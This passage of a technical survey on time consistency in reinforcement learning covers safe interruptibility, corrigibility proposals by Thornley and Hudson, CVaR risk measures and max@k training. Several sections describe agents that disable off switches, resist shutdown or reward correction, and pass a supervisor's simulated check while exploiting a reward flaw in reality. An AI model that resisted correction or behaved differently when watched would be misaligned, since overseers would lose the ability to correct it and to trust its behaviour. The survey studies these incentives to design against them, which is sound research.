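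An agent that accepts a penalty to restrict its later choices is usually time-inconsistent, as in Strotz's account of precommitment. But the inconsistency here arguably comes from leaving the restriction out of the model. If the state includes whether the robot can move south, the penalty becomes an ordinary reward that depends on states and actions. The theorem then applies, and the robot's optimal policy is time-consistent.

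This is correct, but the robot still blocks itself. In the new description, it is moving to a state where penalties are lower. To change its behaviour, the designers would have to make the penalty independent of what the robot can do, for example by penalising only physical changes such as a broken vase.

### Which algorithms ignore intervention?

A designer who wants an agent to ignore upcoming changes to its reward needs to know which learning methods produce that behavior. Most of the evidence is about a related case, in which an operator overrides the agent's actions but doesn't change its reward.

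*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying them in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot now gets only 0.5 on average for going out, so it learns to stay indoors, although the operator still prefers it to fetch boxes. In a worse case, a robot might learn to disable the button that interrupts it.

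Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as something that temporarily replaces the agent's policy, not as part of the task. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during learning, it comes to behave as if no one will interrupt it again. Whether an agent does this depends on how it learns from each step.

*Q-learning* keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it moves the estimate towards

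r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

This target uses the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next. *Sarsa*, a closely related method, uses the next action that the agent really takes:

r + γ Q(s′, a′).

If the operator forces a bad action at s′, Sarsa lowers its value estimate for the action that led there. Q-learning does not, because its update uses the highest estimated value at s′, regardless of which action the agent takes.

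Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a two-state example in which γ is 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state for a reward of 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8 if it stays forever. It can also alternate between the two states for a reward of 1 per step, which is worth 2. But in the second state an operator may force it to take an action that gives no reward. If this happens at least half the time, alternating is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the first state, while Q-learning still learns to alternate. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to calculate the target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

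The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the operator cannot interrupt it every time from the start but can raise the probability of interruption gradually toward 1. Orseau and Armstrong also point out that ignoring interruptions is sometimes undesirable. If an operator switches a robot off at two o'clock every night, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, which it can do only if it takes the interruption into account.

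They left open whether the same is possible for methods that search directly for a policy with a high score. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested one such method, evolution strategies, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that earn more reward. They compared it with Q-learning and two versions of Sarsa. "Empirical" Sarsa learns from the action the agent actually takes, while "virtual" Sarsa learns from an action drawn from its policy.

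In one gridworld, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. A third tests how agents respond to oversight by letting them choose between doing a task in a simulation and in reality. In the simulation, an agent gets a reward of 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward and 0 for doing the task properly. In reality, it gets 3 for exploiting the flaw and 2 for doing the task properly. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, and the agent gets a reward of −3.

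| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Response to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw in both settings and is caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses reality, does the task properly when simulated and exploits the flaw in reality |

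The oversight results were the same in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies produced the highest reward and the most worrying policy, which passes the supervisor's check by behaving differently when simulated. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, despite their lower reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

The off-switch and whisky results come from the same property. An algorithm that ignores interference with its actions leaves the off switch alone, but it also doesn't account for how drinking will make it clumsy. Designers can get both cases right only by choosing which kinds of interference the algorithm treats as part of the environment.

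Langlois and Everitt conclude that the difference depends on the objective that an algorithm satisfies in the long run. Methods that maximise the total reward of complete episodes take interference into account, because it affects the total. Earlier researchers had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa rules this out, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions.

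None of these experiments changes the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the results carry over to reward changes, so that some forms of Sarsa would foresee the change and Q-learning would ignore it. This is unconfirmed but plausible, since the question is whether the agent plans as if its present policy will continue, whether or not the reward changes.

### Does time consistency lead to resistance?

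Everitt and colleagues recount an argument that Stephen Omohundro made in 2008. An agent whose reward function changes will pursue different things. Its later actions will then usually be worse, by the standard of its present function, than those it would otherwise have taken. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its present function, and so to resist anyone who tries to correct it.

The argument assumes an agent that foresees the change and evaluates the result by its present reward function. The agent that ignores changes doesn't foresee this one, so it lets the user correct it. The standard agent does foresee it, but doesn't evaluate the result by its present reward function. It would give up some reward to prevent the cut from 300 to 150, but also to bring about the rise from 200 to 400.

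An agent does not have to be time-consistent to resist a change to its reward. In the example, the agent that resists both changes is time-inconsistent, because its later self would abandon the plan that is best at s₀. It resists in order to hold its later self to that plan, like Strotz's planner who binds himself. Someone who sees an agent keep to its plans cannot conclude from this alone that it would resist a new reward function.

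A time-consistent agent can still have good reason to resist being switched off. Suppose the operator is certain to switch the agent off when it reaches s₁, ending the episode with no further reward. Moving on is then worth nothing, so the agent would stop at s₀ for 113. If it could prevent the shutdown, it would get 243, so it would give up as much as 130 in reward at s₀ to prevent it. Its reward function never changes, and its plan is consistent throughout. It resists because it foresees the shutdown and would lose reward from it. A time-consistent agent that didn't foresee the shutdown would not resist.

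### No preference about when to stop

Two recent proposals are meant to remove an agent's reason to care about shutdown or correction, even if it foresees them. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths, where a run ends when someone shuts the agent down. Among runs of the same length, the agent still prefers the ones where it does its job better.

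Thornley says an agent prefers one option to another when it reliably chooses the first over the second. Suppose an agent prefers a long run in which it makes $2 to a long run in which it makes $1. If it finds a short run exactly as good as the $1 long run, it must prefer the $2 long run to the short one. It can therefore be indifferent between the short run and at most one of the long runs. In every other case, it has some reason to delay or hasten shutdown.

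This conclusion assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or values them exactly equally. Thornley gives the example of a person who has no preference between a career as an accountant and one as a clown. If the person valued the two careers exactly equally, adding a dollar to one salary would make them prefer that career, but it doesn't. An agent could similarly lack a preference between every short run and every long one, and still prefer $2 to $1 between runs of the same length.

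Thornley argues that such an agent would not accept a loss to make a long run more likely. If humans ensure that tampering with the shutdown button always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off, the agent will leave the button alone. To train such agents, he proposes giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose runs of the same length, so that they learn to vary the length at random. In small gridworlds, agents trained this way delayed their shutdown about half the time, and they collected the most valuable coin available whether or not they delayed it.

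Thornley's proposal is about when the agent stops. If an operator changes the agent's reward and lets it continue, the run may be just as long as it would have been without the change, and the agent may then prefer one run to the other. Thornley distinguishes his aim from the broader one of *corrigibility*, which also includes letting people modify the agent.

Another objection, from *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), applies to a version of Thornley's proposal in which agents decide as if they could not affect how long they will run. Their choices may then depend heavily on what would happen in very unlikely cases. Suppose two actions earn the same in a short run. In a long run, the first would earn 1,000 and the second 100, but the first makes a long run almost impossible and the second makes it almost certain. An agent that ignores its effect on the length chooses the first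 and almost never gets the 1,000.

### Hudson's transformation

Hudson's own proposal covers goal changes as well as shutdown, which he treats as switching the agent's goal to stopping immediately. It converts any ordinary goal into a new one that should lead the agent to do the same work without resisting updates.

The designers first let the agent reject an update at no cost, as part of whatever action it takes. It then has no reason to spend effort on avoiding updates in other ways. Next they estimate how much each action would be worth under the original goal if the agent rejected updates. They pay the agent this amount immediately, whether it accepts or rejects, and add a small bonus δ for accepting. The new reward is

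R_C(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ
R_C(s, a, reject) = Q(s, a, reject),

where Q is the value under the original goal. The new discount factor is zero, so the agent gives no weight to its reward at later steps.

Suppose a task is worth 100 to the agent, unplugging the off switch reduces its reward by 10, and δ is 1. A human will certainly ask the agent to stop unless it has unplugged the switch.

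| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, ignore a request to stop | 100 | 100 |
| Do the task, obey a request to stop | 0 | 101 |
| Unplug the switch, ignore a request | 90 | 90 |
| Unplug the switch, obey a request | 90 | 91 |

Under the original goal, the agent ignores the request. If the designers only removed the option to ignore it, the agent would unplug the switch. Under the new goal, the agent leaves the switch alone and obeys the request.

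At every step, the agent acts as if it will keep its original goal, like the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds world that ignores changes, but it can know that a change is coming. It gains nothing by preventing the change, because its reward at this step doesn't depend on what happens later. It still takes the future into account, because the reward for each action is an estimate of long-term value.

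Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal has no incentive to avoid updates and performs as well as one with the original goal until the first update arrives. The original goal must not reward preventing updates, and the environment must respond the same way to agents with either goal. Sabotaging the update channel must also have some downside for the agent, because the new goal does not discourage sabotage that has none.

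In the first of Hudson's two gridworld experiments, an agent has to cross two squares to reach a goal worth 32. Each square triggers a shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time, and only one of the two signals is legitimate. The agent can press a button to disable either square. It should disable the square with the illegitimate signal and accept the legitimate one. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times.

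When both squares were active, the agent with the transformed goal accepted the legitimate shutdown in 89 per cent of runs, close to the maximum possible, compared with 6 per cent for a standard agent. An agent that could not reject the signal disabled the legitimate square in 62.5 per cent of runs. When there was no legitimate signal, the agent with the transformed goal reached the goal every time.

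Hudson also trained an agent that received a reward of 128 for accepting the legitimate shutdown, four times the reward for the goal. An optimal agent would accept, but this one did so in only 9 per cent of runs. The experiment therefore partly measures how quickly each type of agent learned, as well as what its objective encourages.

In the second experiment, an agent earns reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. When it picks an unripe fruit that a human is supervising, it usually receives an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. Across maps with different amounts of fruit, the transformed agent accepted the update 95 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a standard agent. An agent that could not reject updates learned to avoid supervised fruit. On the maps with the most fruit, it picked an average of 0.3 supervised fruit, compared with 7.8 for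 the standard agent, and it also picked fewer ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, a large reward for accepting worked almost as well as the transformation, but where fruit was scarce, the agent given this reward accepted only 74 per cent of the time.

Both experiments used small neural networks in simple worlds where Hudson could define exactly what counts as a legitimate update. For an agent with broader abilities, the designers would have to give it a way to always reject an update without penalty, and train it never to use that option.

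## What if the objective is not an expected sum of rewards?

Hudson's agents, like the others so far, maximise an expected sum of rewards. Designers often want something else, such as a limit on how often an agent does harm, protection against the worst outcomes, or the best result from several attempts. An agent with one of these objectives can reject the plan it started with, even if it has a fixed reward function, a perfect memory and no discounting.

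### Why the proof needs an expectation

The proof by replacement relies on improvements to a plan in one state it reaches also improving the whole plan. This holds for the expected return because it is *linear* in the probabilities of outcomes, meaning that mixing two distributions over outcomes in some proportion mixes their expected returns in the same proportion.

Variance is not linear in this way. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) describes a decision-maker who incurs two costs and wants the lowest expected total, but must keep the variance of the total below 25. The first cost is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second is normally 10, which makes the total 10 or 20, with a variance of exactly 25. To stay within the limit, she plans to incur a second cost of 20 instead of 10 whenever the first is 0, so that the total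 is always 20. Once the first cost is known to be 0, this plan looks irrational, because no uncertainty remains and a second cost of 10 would also satisfy the limit.

*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) traces the time inconsistency of both mean-variance preferences and cumulative prospect theory to the same nonlinearity. Cumulative prospect theory is a model of human choice in which people act on distorted probabilities.

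Some objectives look nonlinear but are harmless. Suppose an agent with total reward G maximises

(1/β) log E[e^(βG)],

where a positive β makes it seek risk and a negative β makes it avoid risk. The ranking of plans depends only on the expectation inside the logarithm. Without discounting, the rewards already received multiply e^(βG) by the same factor for every remaining plan, so they don't affect the ranking either. Chow and Pavone accordingly list this measure, called entropic risk, among the time-consistent ones.

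### A limit on bad states

Chong and colleagues analyse an example by Haviv from 1996. A process starts in state x. With probability 1/2 it moves into a group of states that it never leaves, where it earns nothing. Otherwise it reaches y, where the agent makes its only decision. Some states in each group are bad.

| Where the process ends up | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|
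| Group 1, by chance from x | $0 | 20% |
| Group 2, if the agent picks a at y | $10 | at most 5% |
| Group 3, if the agent picks b at y | $20 | 10% |

The average share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 per cent. For an agent that starts at x, picking b at y gives an average of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 per cent, which is too high, so it has to plan to pick a. But an agent that starts at y is allowed to pick b, because 10 per cent is within the limit. If the agent that came from x reapplies the limit when it reaches y, it will switch to b and double its reward.

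Chong and colleagues repair the principle of optimality by changing the limit at y. Group 1 uses 20 per cent in half of all cases, so the allowance left for y is

(12.5 − 0.5 × 20) / 0.5 = 5 per cent.

This allowance permits only a, and the original plan is still the best one. They prove that the same kind of adjustment works at every state an optimal plan reaches, under conditions that make the plan optimal from the start.

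They suspect that this would not satisfy Haviv. Once the agent is at y, it knows that it will never enter group 1, yet what happens in group 1 is the only reason it isn't allowed to pick b.

The adjusted limit can also become too loose. In another of their examples, a person has a small chance of winning a lottery and may be broke at most 30 per cent of the time on average. If she doesn't win, she can buy a yacht and be broke 40 per cent of the time, or do without and be broke 20 per cent of the time. She has to do without, which leaves some of the allowance unused in the likely case, and the formula transfers all of it to the unlikely one. If her chance of winning is 1 in 100, the formula would let her be broke 1,020 per cent of the time after a win, so it no longer restricts her. The best plan is then to squander the winnings, because a win is too rare to push the average above 30 per cent.

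Haviv preferred to apply the limit separately to every possible course of events. A lottery winner could then no longer squander the money. But this would rule out every policy in Haviv's example, because the process enters group 1 half the time whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest imposing the limit only on outcomes that the agent's decision can affect, which here means groups 2 and 3. The best choice is then b from both x and y.

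This restores consistency, but the process now spends 15 per cent of its time in bad states on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the limit. An operator who must keep a whole fleet of robots below 12.5 per cent needs the robots at y to make up for those in group 1. If the limit is meant to protect the people affected by one particular robot, the other robots' behaviour is irrelevant.

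An agent that follows the adjusted limit has to keep track of how much of its allowance is left. Chow and Pavone make the remaining allowance part of the state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and how to divide the allowance among the possible next states. The value of a state together with an allowance then satisfies a Bellman equation, provided the risk measure in the constraint is time-consistent. An agent at y with 5 per cent left is in a different state from one at y with 12.5 per cent left, so the two can act differently without inconsistency.

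### Guarding against the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is called the risk level. At α = 0.1, it is the average over the worst tenth. At α = 1 it equals the expected return, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return. Banking regulators use it, and designers of robots and vehicles have adopted it for situations where avoiding a rare disaster matters more than achieving a good average.

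*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 0.1. An agent makes a move that has a 90 per cent chance of earning 2 and a 10 per cent chance of leading to state B. At B it can go right for a certain 0, or left for a 90 per cent chance of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of −2.

| Choice at B | CVaR judged at the start | CVaR judged at B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0 |
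| Left | 0.7 | −2 |

From the start, the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the runs that reach B, so the agent averages over everything that can happen there and plans to go left, which has the better average. Once the agent is at B, the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes is the loss of 2, so it goes right.

One way to restore time consistency is to change the risk level along the way. If α rises from 0.1 to 1 when the agent reaches B, the agent judges its options by their average and goes left as planned. Another way is to use *nested CVaR*, in which the agent applies CVaR at every step to the values it has calculated for the next step. This agent plans from the start to go right, and does so.

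The second repair can make an agent extremely cautious, because the worst tenth of the worst tenth is only one outcome in a hundred. In a longer version of the example, Gagne and Dayan's nested agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a tiny chance of losing 5.

Most other risk measures have the same problem. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) considers measures that depend only on the probabilities of outcomes and are *coherent*, meaning they meet four standard requirements. One requirement is that doubling every loss doubles the risk. Among these measures, only the expectation and the worst case can be calculated step by step from later measures of the same kind.

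Even optimizing for the worst case doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose an agent loses 10 half the time and otherwise reaches a state where it can choose between losing 5 and losing nothing. The worst outcome is a loss of 10 whatever it chooses, so at the start, a plan to lose 5 is as good as a plan to lose nothing. If the agent reaches the state where it has to choose, losing 5 is no longer optimal.

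Shapiro and Li also show that, for a given policy, one can often construct later risk measures that make it time-consistent. The policy only has to meet mild conditions, chiefly that no other policy is uniformly better. Calling a risk-averse policy time-consistent is therefore uninformative unless one also states how the agent judges risk at later points.

### A popular method that fails

Changing the risk level along the way seems well suited to dynamic programming, because the state can include the current risk level just as it can include a remaining allowance. An algorithm from 2015 did this, and many later algorithms used the same approach, including some for planning how automated vehicles move. Researchers believed the 2015 algorithm would find the best policy if it divided the range of risk levels finely enough.

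Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) disproved this in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* with a small example at α = 0.5. Two states are equally likely. In s₂ the agent receives 10. In s₁ it can take 0 for certain, or gamble on a 60 per cent chance of 100 against a 40 per cent chance of −50. The worst half of its outcomes average 0 if it takes the 0 and −14 if it gambles. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the algorithm returns 4.

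CVaR is equivalent to a game in which an opponent sees the agent's policy and then shifts weight towards the states where that policy does badly. The more weight the opponent puts on s₁, the higher the risk level there, and the closer the agent comes to judging s₁ by its average. The error arises because the algorithm finds the best action separately for each risk level, as if the agent could see the opponent's weights before acting. For any given weights, one of the two actions is worth at least 4, but neither action is worth that much for all weights. Dividing the risk levels more finely doesn't change this. The algorithm gives the right value for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level.

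In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) studied a version of the example with a third action in s₁, which is the best one at α = 0.5. The algorithm's policy takes the 0 instead, because it gambles in s₁ only if the risk level there is above 0.5, and it arrives with exactly 0.5. But once it takes the 0, the runs through s₁ are exactly the worst half of its outcomes, so a correct calculation would give them a risk level of 1, at which the policy would have gambled. The algorithm therefore assigns the policy a value that its actual behaviour doesn't achieve.

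They also show that no policy based on the state and the current risk level can be optimal for every starting risk level. In their example, agents that start at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach s₁ with a level of 0.5, but each should take a different action there. They advise training a separate policy for each starting level.

Hau and colleagues point out that an older repair, adding the reward received so far to the state, is unaffected. It uses another formula for CVaR:

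CVaR = max over z of [ z − (average shortfall below z) / α ].

For any fixed target z, the average shortfall is an ordinary expectation, so the agent can solve the problem by dynamic programming if it keeps track of its total so far. It then picks the target with the best result. In Gagne and Dayan's example, a target of 1 works. At B, going right always falls short by 1, while going left falls short by 3 one time in ten, an average of 0.3. An agent that keeps this target goes left as planned. This method requires a lot of computation because the running total can take very many values.

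### The best of several attempts

Developers often let a language model try a hard problem several times and keep the best answer. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines *max@k* as the expected highest reward among k independent attempts by the same policy. If each attempt is either right or wrong, *max@k* is the probability that at least one is right, which is called *pass@k*.

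Max@k favours variable results. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares a policy that always earns 6 with one that earns 5 on average. If the second policy earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, the better of two attempts averages 7.5, so that policy scores higher under max@2.

This preference can change partway through an attempt. Suppose the agent gets k = 2 attempts, and each ends with a reward of 0.6 half the time. Otherwise the attempt reaches state y, where the agent chooses between a certain 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1 with a 28 per cent chance and 0 otherwise. Both attempts follow the same policy, and neither can see the other.

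| Policy at y | Max@2 judged from the start | Max@2 judged afresh at y |
|---|---|---|
| Take 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.500 |
| Gamble | 0.626 | 0.482 |

From the start, a policy that takes the 0.5 scores 0.6 unless both attempts reach y, when it scores 0.5, so its average is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575. With the gamble, each attempt earns 1 with probability 0.14, 0.6 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.36. The better of the two results is 1 with probability 1 − 0.86² = 0.2604, 0 with probability 0.36² = 0.1296, and 0.6 with the remaining probability of 0.61, so the average is 0.2604 + 0.61 × 0.6 = 0.626. If both attempts begin at y, the gamble averages 1 − 0.72² = 0.482, which is less than the certain 0.5.

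The best choice at y depends on where the attempts begin, because that affects what the other attempt can earn. If both begin at the start, the other attempt will often earn 0.6, in which case a result of 0.5 adds nothing and losing the gamble does no harm. If both begin at y, neither can earn 0.6.

Randomising narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. Let q be the probability of gambling at y. The score evaluated at the start is 0.575 + 0.126q − 0.0746q², which is highest at q ≈ 0.84. The score evaluated afresh at y is 0.5 + 0.28q − 0.2984q², which is highest at q ≈ 0.47.

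As with the absent-minded driver, the plan passes a weaker test, in which the agent at y changes only its present choice and assumes that the other attempt starts from the beginning and gambles at y with probability 0.84. The expected score is then about 0.609 whether the agent takes the 0.5 or gambles, so it has no reason to depart from the plan. A training algorithm that scores pairs of complete attempts would also move the probability of gambling towards 0.84, because it never evaluates the policy starting from y. If developers instead restarted both attempts from y and scored the better continuation, training would move that probability towards 0.47.

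### Right-or-wrong rewards

Pass@k avoids this problem if the agent optimises exactly. Let w be the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − w)ᵏ,

which rises whenever w rises. The success probability w is itself an expectation, so raising the chance of success at any state that the plan reaches also raises w. The policy that is best for a single attempt is therefore best for any number of attempts, and it is time-consistent.

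The choice of k still affects training. Zhang and colleagues show that pass@k multiplies the usual adjustment for a correct answer by k(1 − w)^(k−1). With k = 10, this factor is about 6.3 for a task the model solves 5 per cent of the time and 0.02 for one it solves half the time. This shifts training towards harder tasks, but it doesn't reverse the direction of learning on any task, because the factor is never negative.

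The argument also assumes that the agent can tell tasks apart. Suppose the right answer to a question is "heads" in 60 per cent of cases and "tails" in the rest, and the agent can't tell which case it is in. With one attempt, it should answer "heads". With two attempts at the same question, answering "heads" both times still succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, while guessing at random each time succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Pass@2 depends on more than the average chance of success here, because both attempts have the same hidden answer.

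### Attempts that can learn from earlier ones

Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study a different setting, in which the agent makes its attempts one after another and remembers them all. They show that a *Markovian* policy, which here can depend only on the current state, the step and the attempt number, is no longer enough.

In Poiani and colleagues' simplest example, an agent has two attempts, and its score is the larger of the two rewards. A safe action nearly always earns 0.5, and a risky one earns 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. Suppose the safe action fails one time in ten, earning 0. The best Markovian policy uses each action once and scores 0.5875 on average. An agent with a memory can start with the safe action and take the risky one only if the first attempt succeeded, which raises the average to 0.6075.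 For larger numbers of attempts, the researchers construct tasks in which the advantage of memory approaches at least 24 per cent.

The agent doesn't need to remember everything. They prove that adding two quantities to the state makes an optimal policy possible again:

- the best return from any earlier attempt
- the reward collected so far in the current attempt.

The first quantity determines how much the agent would lose if a gamble failed. An agent that already has a high score loses nothing, while one with a low score may do better to secure a modest gain. The second determines how high a score the gamble could produce, since the same last step can complete a strong attempt or a weak one. Poiani and colleagues give an example in which leaving out either quantity lowers the best achievable score.

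With both quantities in the state, the agent maximises the ordinary expectation of its best score at the end, so the proof by replacement applies. In the example with the 0.6, the agent gambles if its first attempt reaches y. If its second attempt reaches y, it gambles again if it already has 0.6 and takes the certain 0.5 if it has nothing. This plan scores 0.666, against 0.628 for the best randomised policy without memory, and the agent has no reason to abandon it at y.

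Exact planning is still hard, because the two quantities can take exponentially many values. Poiani and colleagues prove that exact planning is NP-hard even with two attempts. Rounding the rewards makes the problem manageable, and the designer can make the resulting error as small as desired by using more computation. The data needed to learn a good policy grows in proportion to the number of attempts, because a small chance of a large reward matters more when the agent can try many times.

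### What researchers have trained

The simplest way to train for max@k is to credit every attempt in a group with the group's best score, so a poor attempt benefits from appearing beside a good one. Zhang and colleagues call this "hitchhiking". Their method instead credits each attempt with how much it would raise the best score among the others, and it did better than the simple method on mathematics problems.

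*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) refines this kind of credit by subtracting a baseline that makes the adjustments within each group add up to zero. Compared with an earlier method, this reduced the random variation in the training signal by 77 per cent on a small Llama model. It also raised average pass@256 across five sets of mathematics problems, by 5.2 per cent on a Qwen model and 2.4 per cent on the Llama model.

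*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the exponential objective with a positive β, which gives a value between the average reward and the maximum. The first test was a choice among 100 actions, with a policy initially concentrated on an action worth 0.6. Ordinary training kept the policy on that action, while training with β of at least 4 found the best action, worth 1. On mathematics problems, the method improved pass@k and matched or improved the success rate of single attempts. Without discounting, an agent that optimises this objective exactly is time-consistent, which is not true of max@k with graded rewards.

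The language models in the last two studies had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether developers train their largest agents this way. The mathematics problems had right-or-wrong answers, and an exact optimiser of pass@k would be time-consistent on them as long as it could tell the problems apart. The conflict at y requires both graded rewards, such as a score for how fast a program runs, and several attempts, each made without information about the others.

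## Do approximate values and limited networks make an agent inconsistent?

An agent that maximised pass@k exactly would be time-consistent, but no agent trained on a large task maximises anything exactly. Such an agent usually stores its policy in a neural network with far fewer adjustable numbers, or *weights*, than the task has states, and it learns from a limited sample of experience. Its policy will therefore fall short of the best one, but that alone doesn't make the agent inconsistent.

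### Suboptimal or inconsistent

In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the agent can stop at s₀ for 113 or move on to s₁, where it can take 200 or wait a step for 300. Suppose a training error leaves it with the policy of moving on and taking the 200. This policy is worth 180 at the start, while waiting for the 300 is worth 243. If the agent also estimates its policy at 180, it does what it expected to do. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) includes the extreme case of a decision-maker who fixes a policy at time zero and cannot modify it. That decision is time-consistent because no deviation is possible.

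An approximate agent becomes inconsistent if it mispredicts what it will do later. Suppose it values moving on at 243, on the assumption that it will wait at s₁. But at s₁ it values taking the money at 200 and waiting at 190. It therefore moves on to get the 300 and then takes the 200. It behaves like the naive host, although its discounting is exponential.

Inconsistency can also appear when someone optimises again from a later state, the test Carpentier and colleagues use to define it. To test a trained agent fairly, one can train the same network from the later state and check whether it now picks a different action.

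### Where the losses come from

The *performance difference lemma* gives the exact cost of an agent's errors. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, state it in terms of the *advantage* of an action. This is how much the agent gains by taking the action once and then returning to its policy π, compared with following π throughout:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(π, s)

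Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. For any other policy π′,

V(π′, s₀) − V(π, s₀) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t when the agent follows π′.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves this in a few lines. At step t, the expected advantage is the expected value of

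rₜ + γV(π, sₜ₊₁) − V(π, sₜ).

When this is multiplied by γᵗ and summed over all steps, the rewards add up to V(π′, s₀). Each later value of π appears twice, with a plus sign from one step and a minus sign from the next, so the two cancel. The last term shrinks to zero when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so only −V(π, s₀) remains of the values of π. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives a version for fixed-length tasks without discounting.

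Let π be an optimal policy and π′ the agent's own. No action has a positive advantage over an optimal policy, so every term is either zero or a loss. The agent's total loss at the start is the discounted sum of its losses at the steps it actually takes. The agent that moves on and takes the 200 makes its only mistake at s₁, which lowers its expected return from the start by 63. If it reached s₁ in only one attempt out of a hundred, the same mistake would lower that return by 0.63.

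Training also gives more weight to mistakes in frequently visited states. When an algorithm improves the value from the start in small steps, it corrects each state in proportion to how often the current policy visits it. Kakade and Langford describe this objective as "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". Rare states get little correction, and off-path states get none from direct experience. A policy with almost no loss at the start can therefore fail the test of optimising again from a later state.

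Neglected states can also keep the agent from finding the best plan at the start. In the risky version of the example, moving on leads to s₁ only half the time. For an agent that would take the 200 at s₁, moving on is worth only 90, so it is right to stop at s₀ for 113. But the optimal plan, moving on and then waiting at s₁, is worth 121.5. With π as the agent's policy and π′ as the optimal policy, the lemma splits the difference of 8.5 into a loss of 23 at s₀ and a gain of 31.5 at s₁. The agent doesn't discover the gain because it doesn't visit s₁. If it occasionally tries moving on but still takes the 200 at s₁, it finds that this earns less on average than stopping.

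Kakade and Langford simulated this problem in a two-state task. The agent at first spent 20 per cent of its time in the second state. As it learned to stay in the first, it visited the second less often and so learned more slowly there. The proportion of time it spent in the second state fell as low as one in ten million, and improvement almost stopped. In another example, an agent walks along a row of 50 states with a goal at the end, and two of its three actions lead backwards. Acting at random, it needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then it has nothing to learn from.

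They recommend starting some attempts from a more even spread of states. Their guarantee for the final policy depends on the ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often training does, taken at the state where that ratio is largest. If an optimal policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a state where training spends 0.1 per cent, the guaranteed bound on the loss is at least 100 times looser than if the two matched everywhere.

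Adding starting states does no harm when the agent stores its values in a table. But Tavakoli and colleagues point out that in a network, making the value estimate for one state more accurate often makes the estimates for others less accurate. Changing where episodes start can then change which policy is best.

### Which starting states should count?

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) examine how limited networks affect optimality in continuing tasks, which have no separate episodes. A table can always represent a policy that is best from every state, but a limited network usually cannot, because one of the policies it can represent is better from some states and another is better from others.

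Suppose a machine spends one step in state x and then stays in state y forever, with γ = 0.9. Action A earns 10 in x and nothing in y. Action B earns 4 in x and 0.5 per step in y. The network is too small to choose different actions in the two states.

| Policy | Value from x | Value from y | Long-run reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 8.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| A in x, B in y (the network cannot represent this) | 14.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

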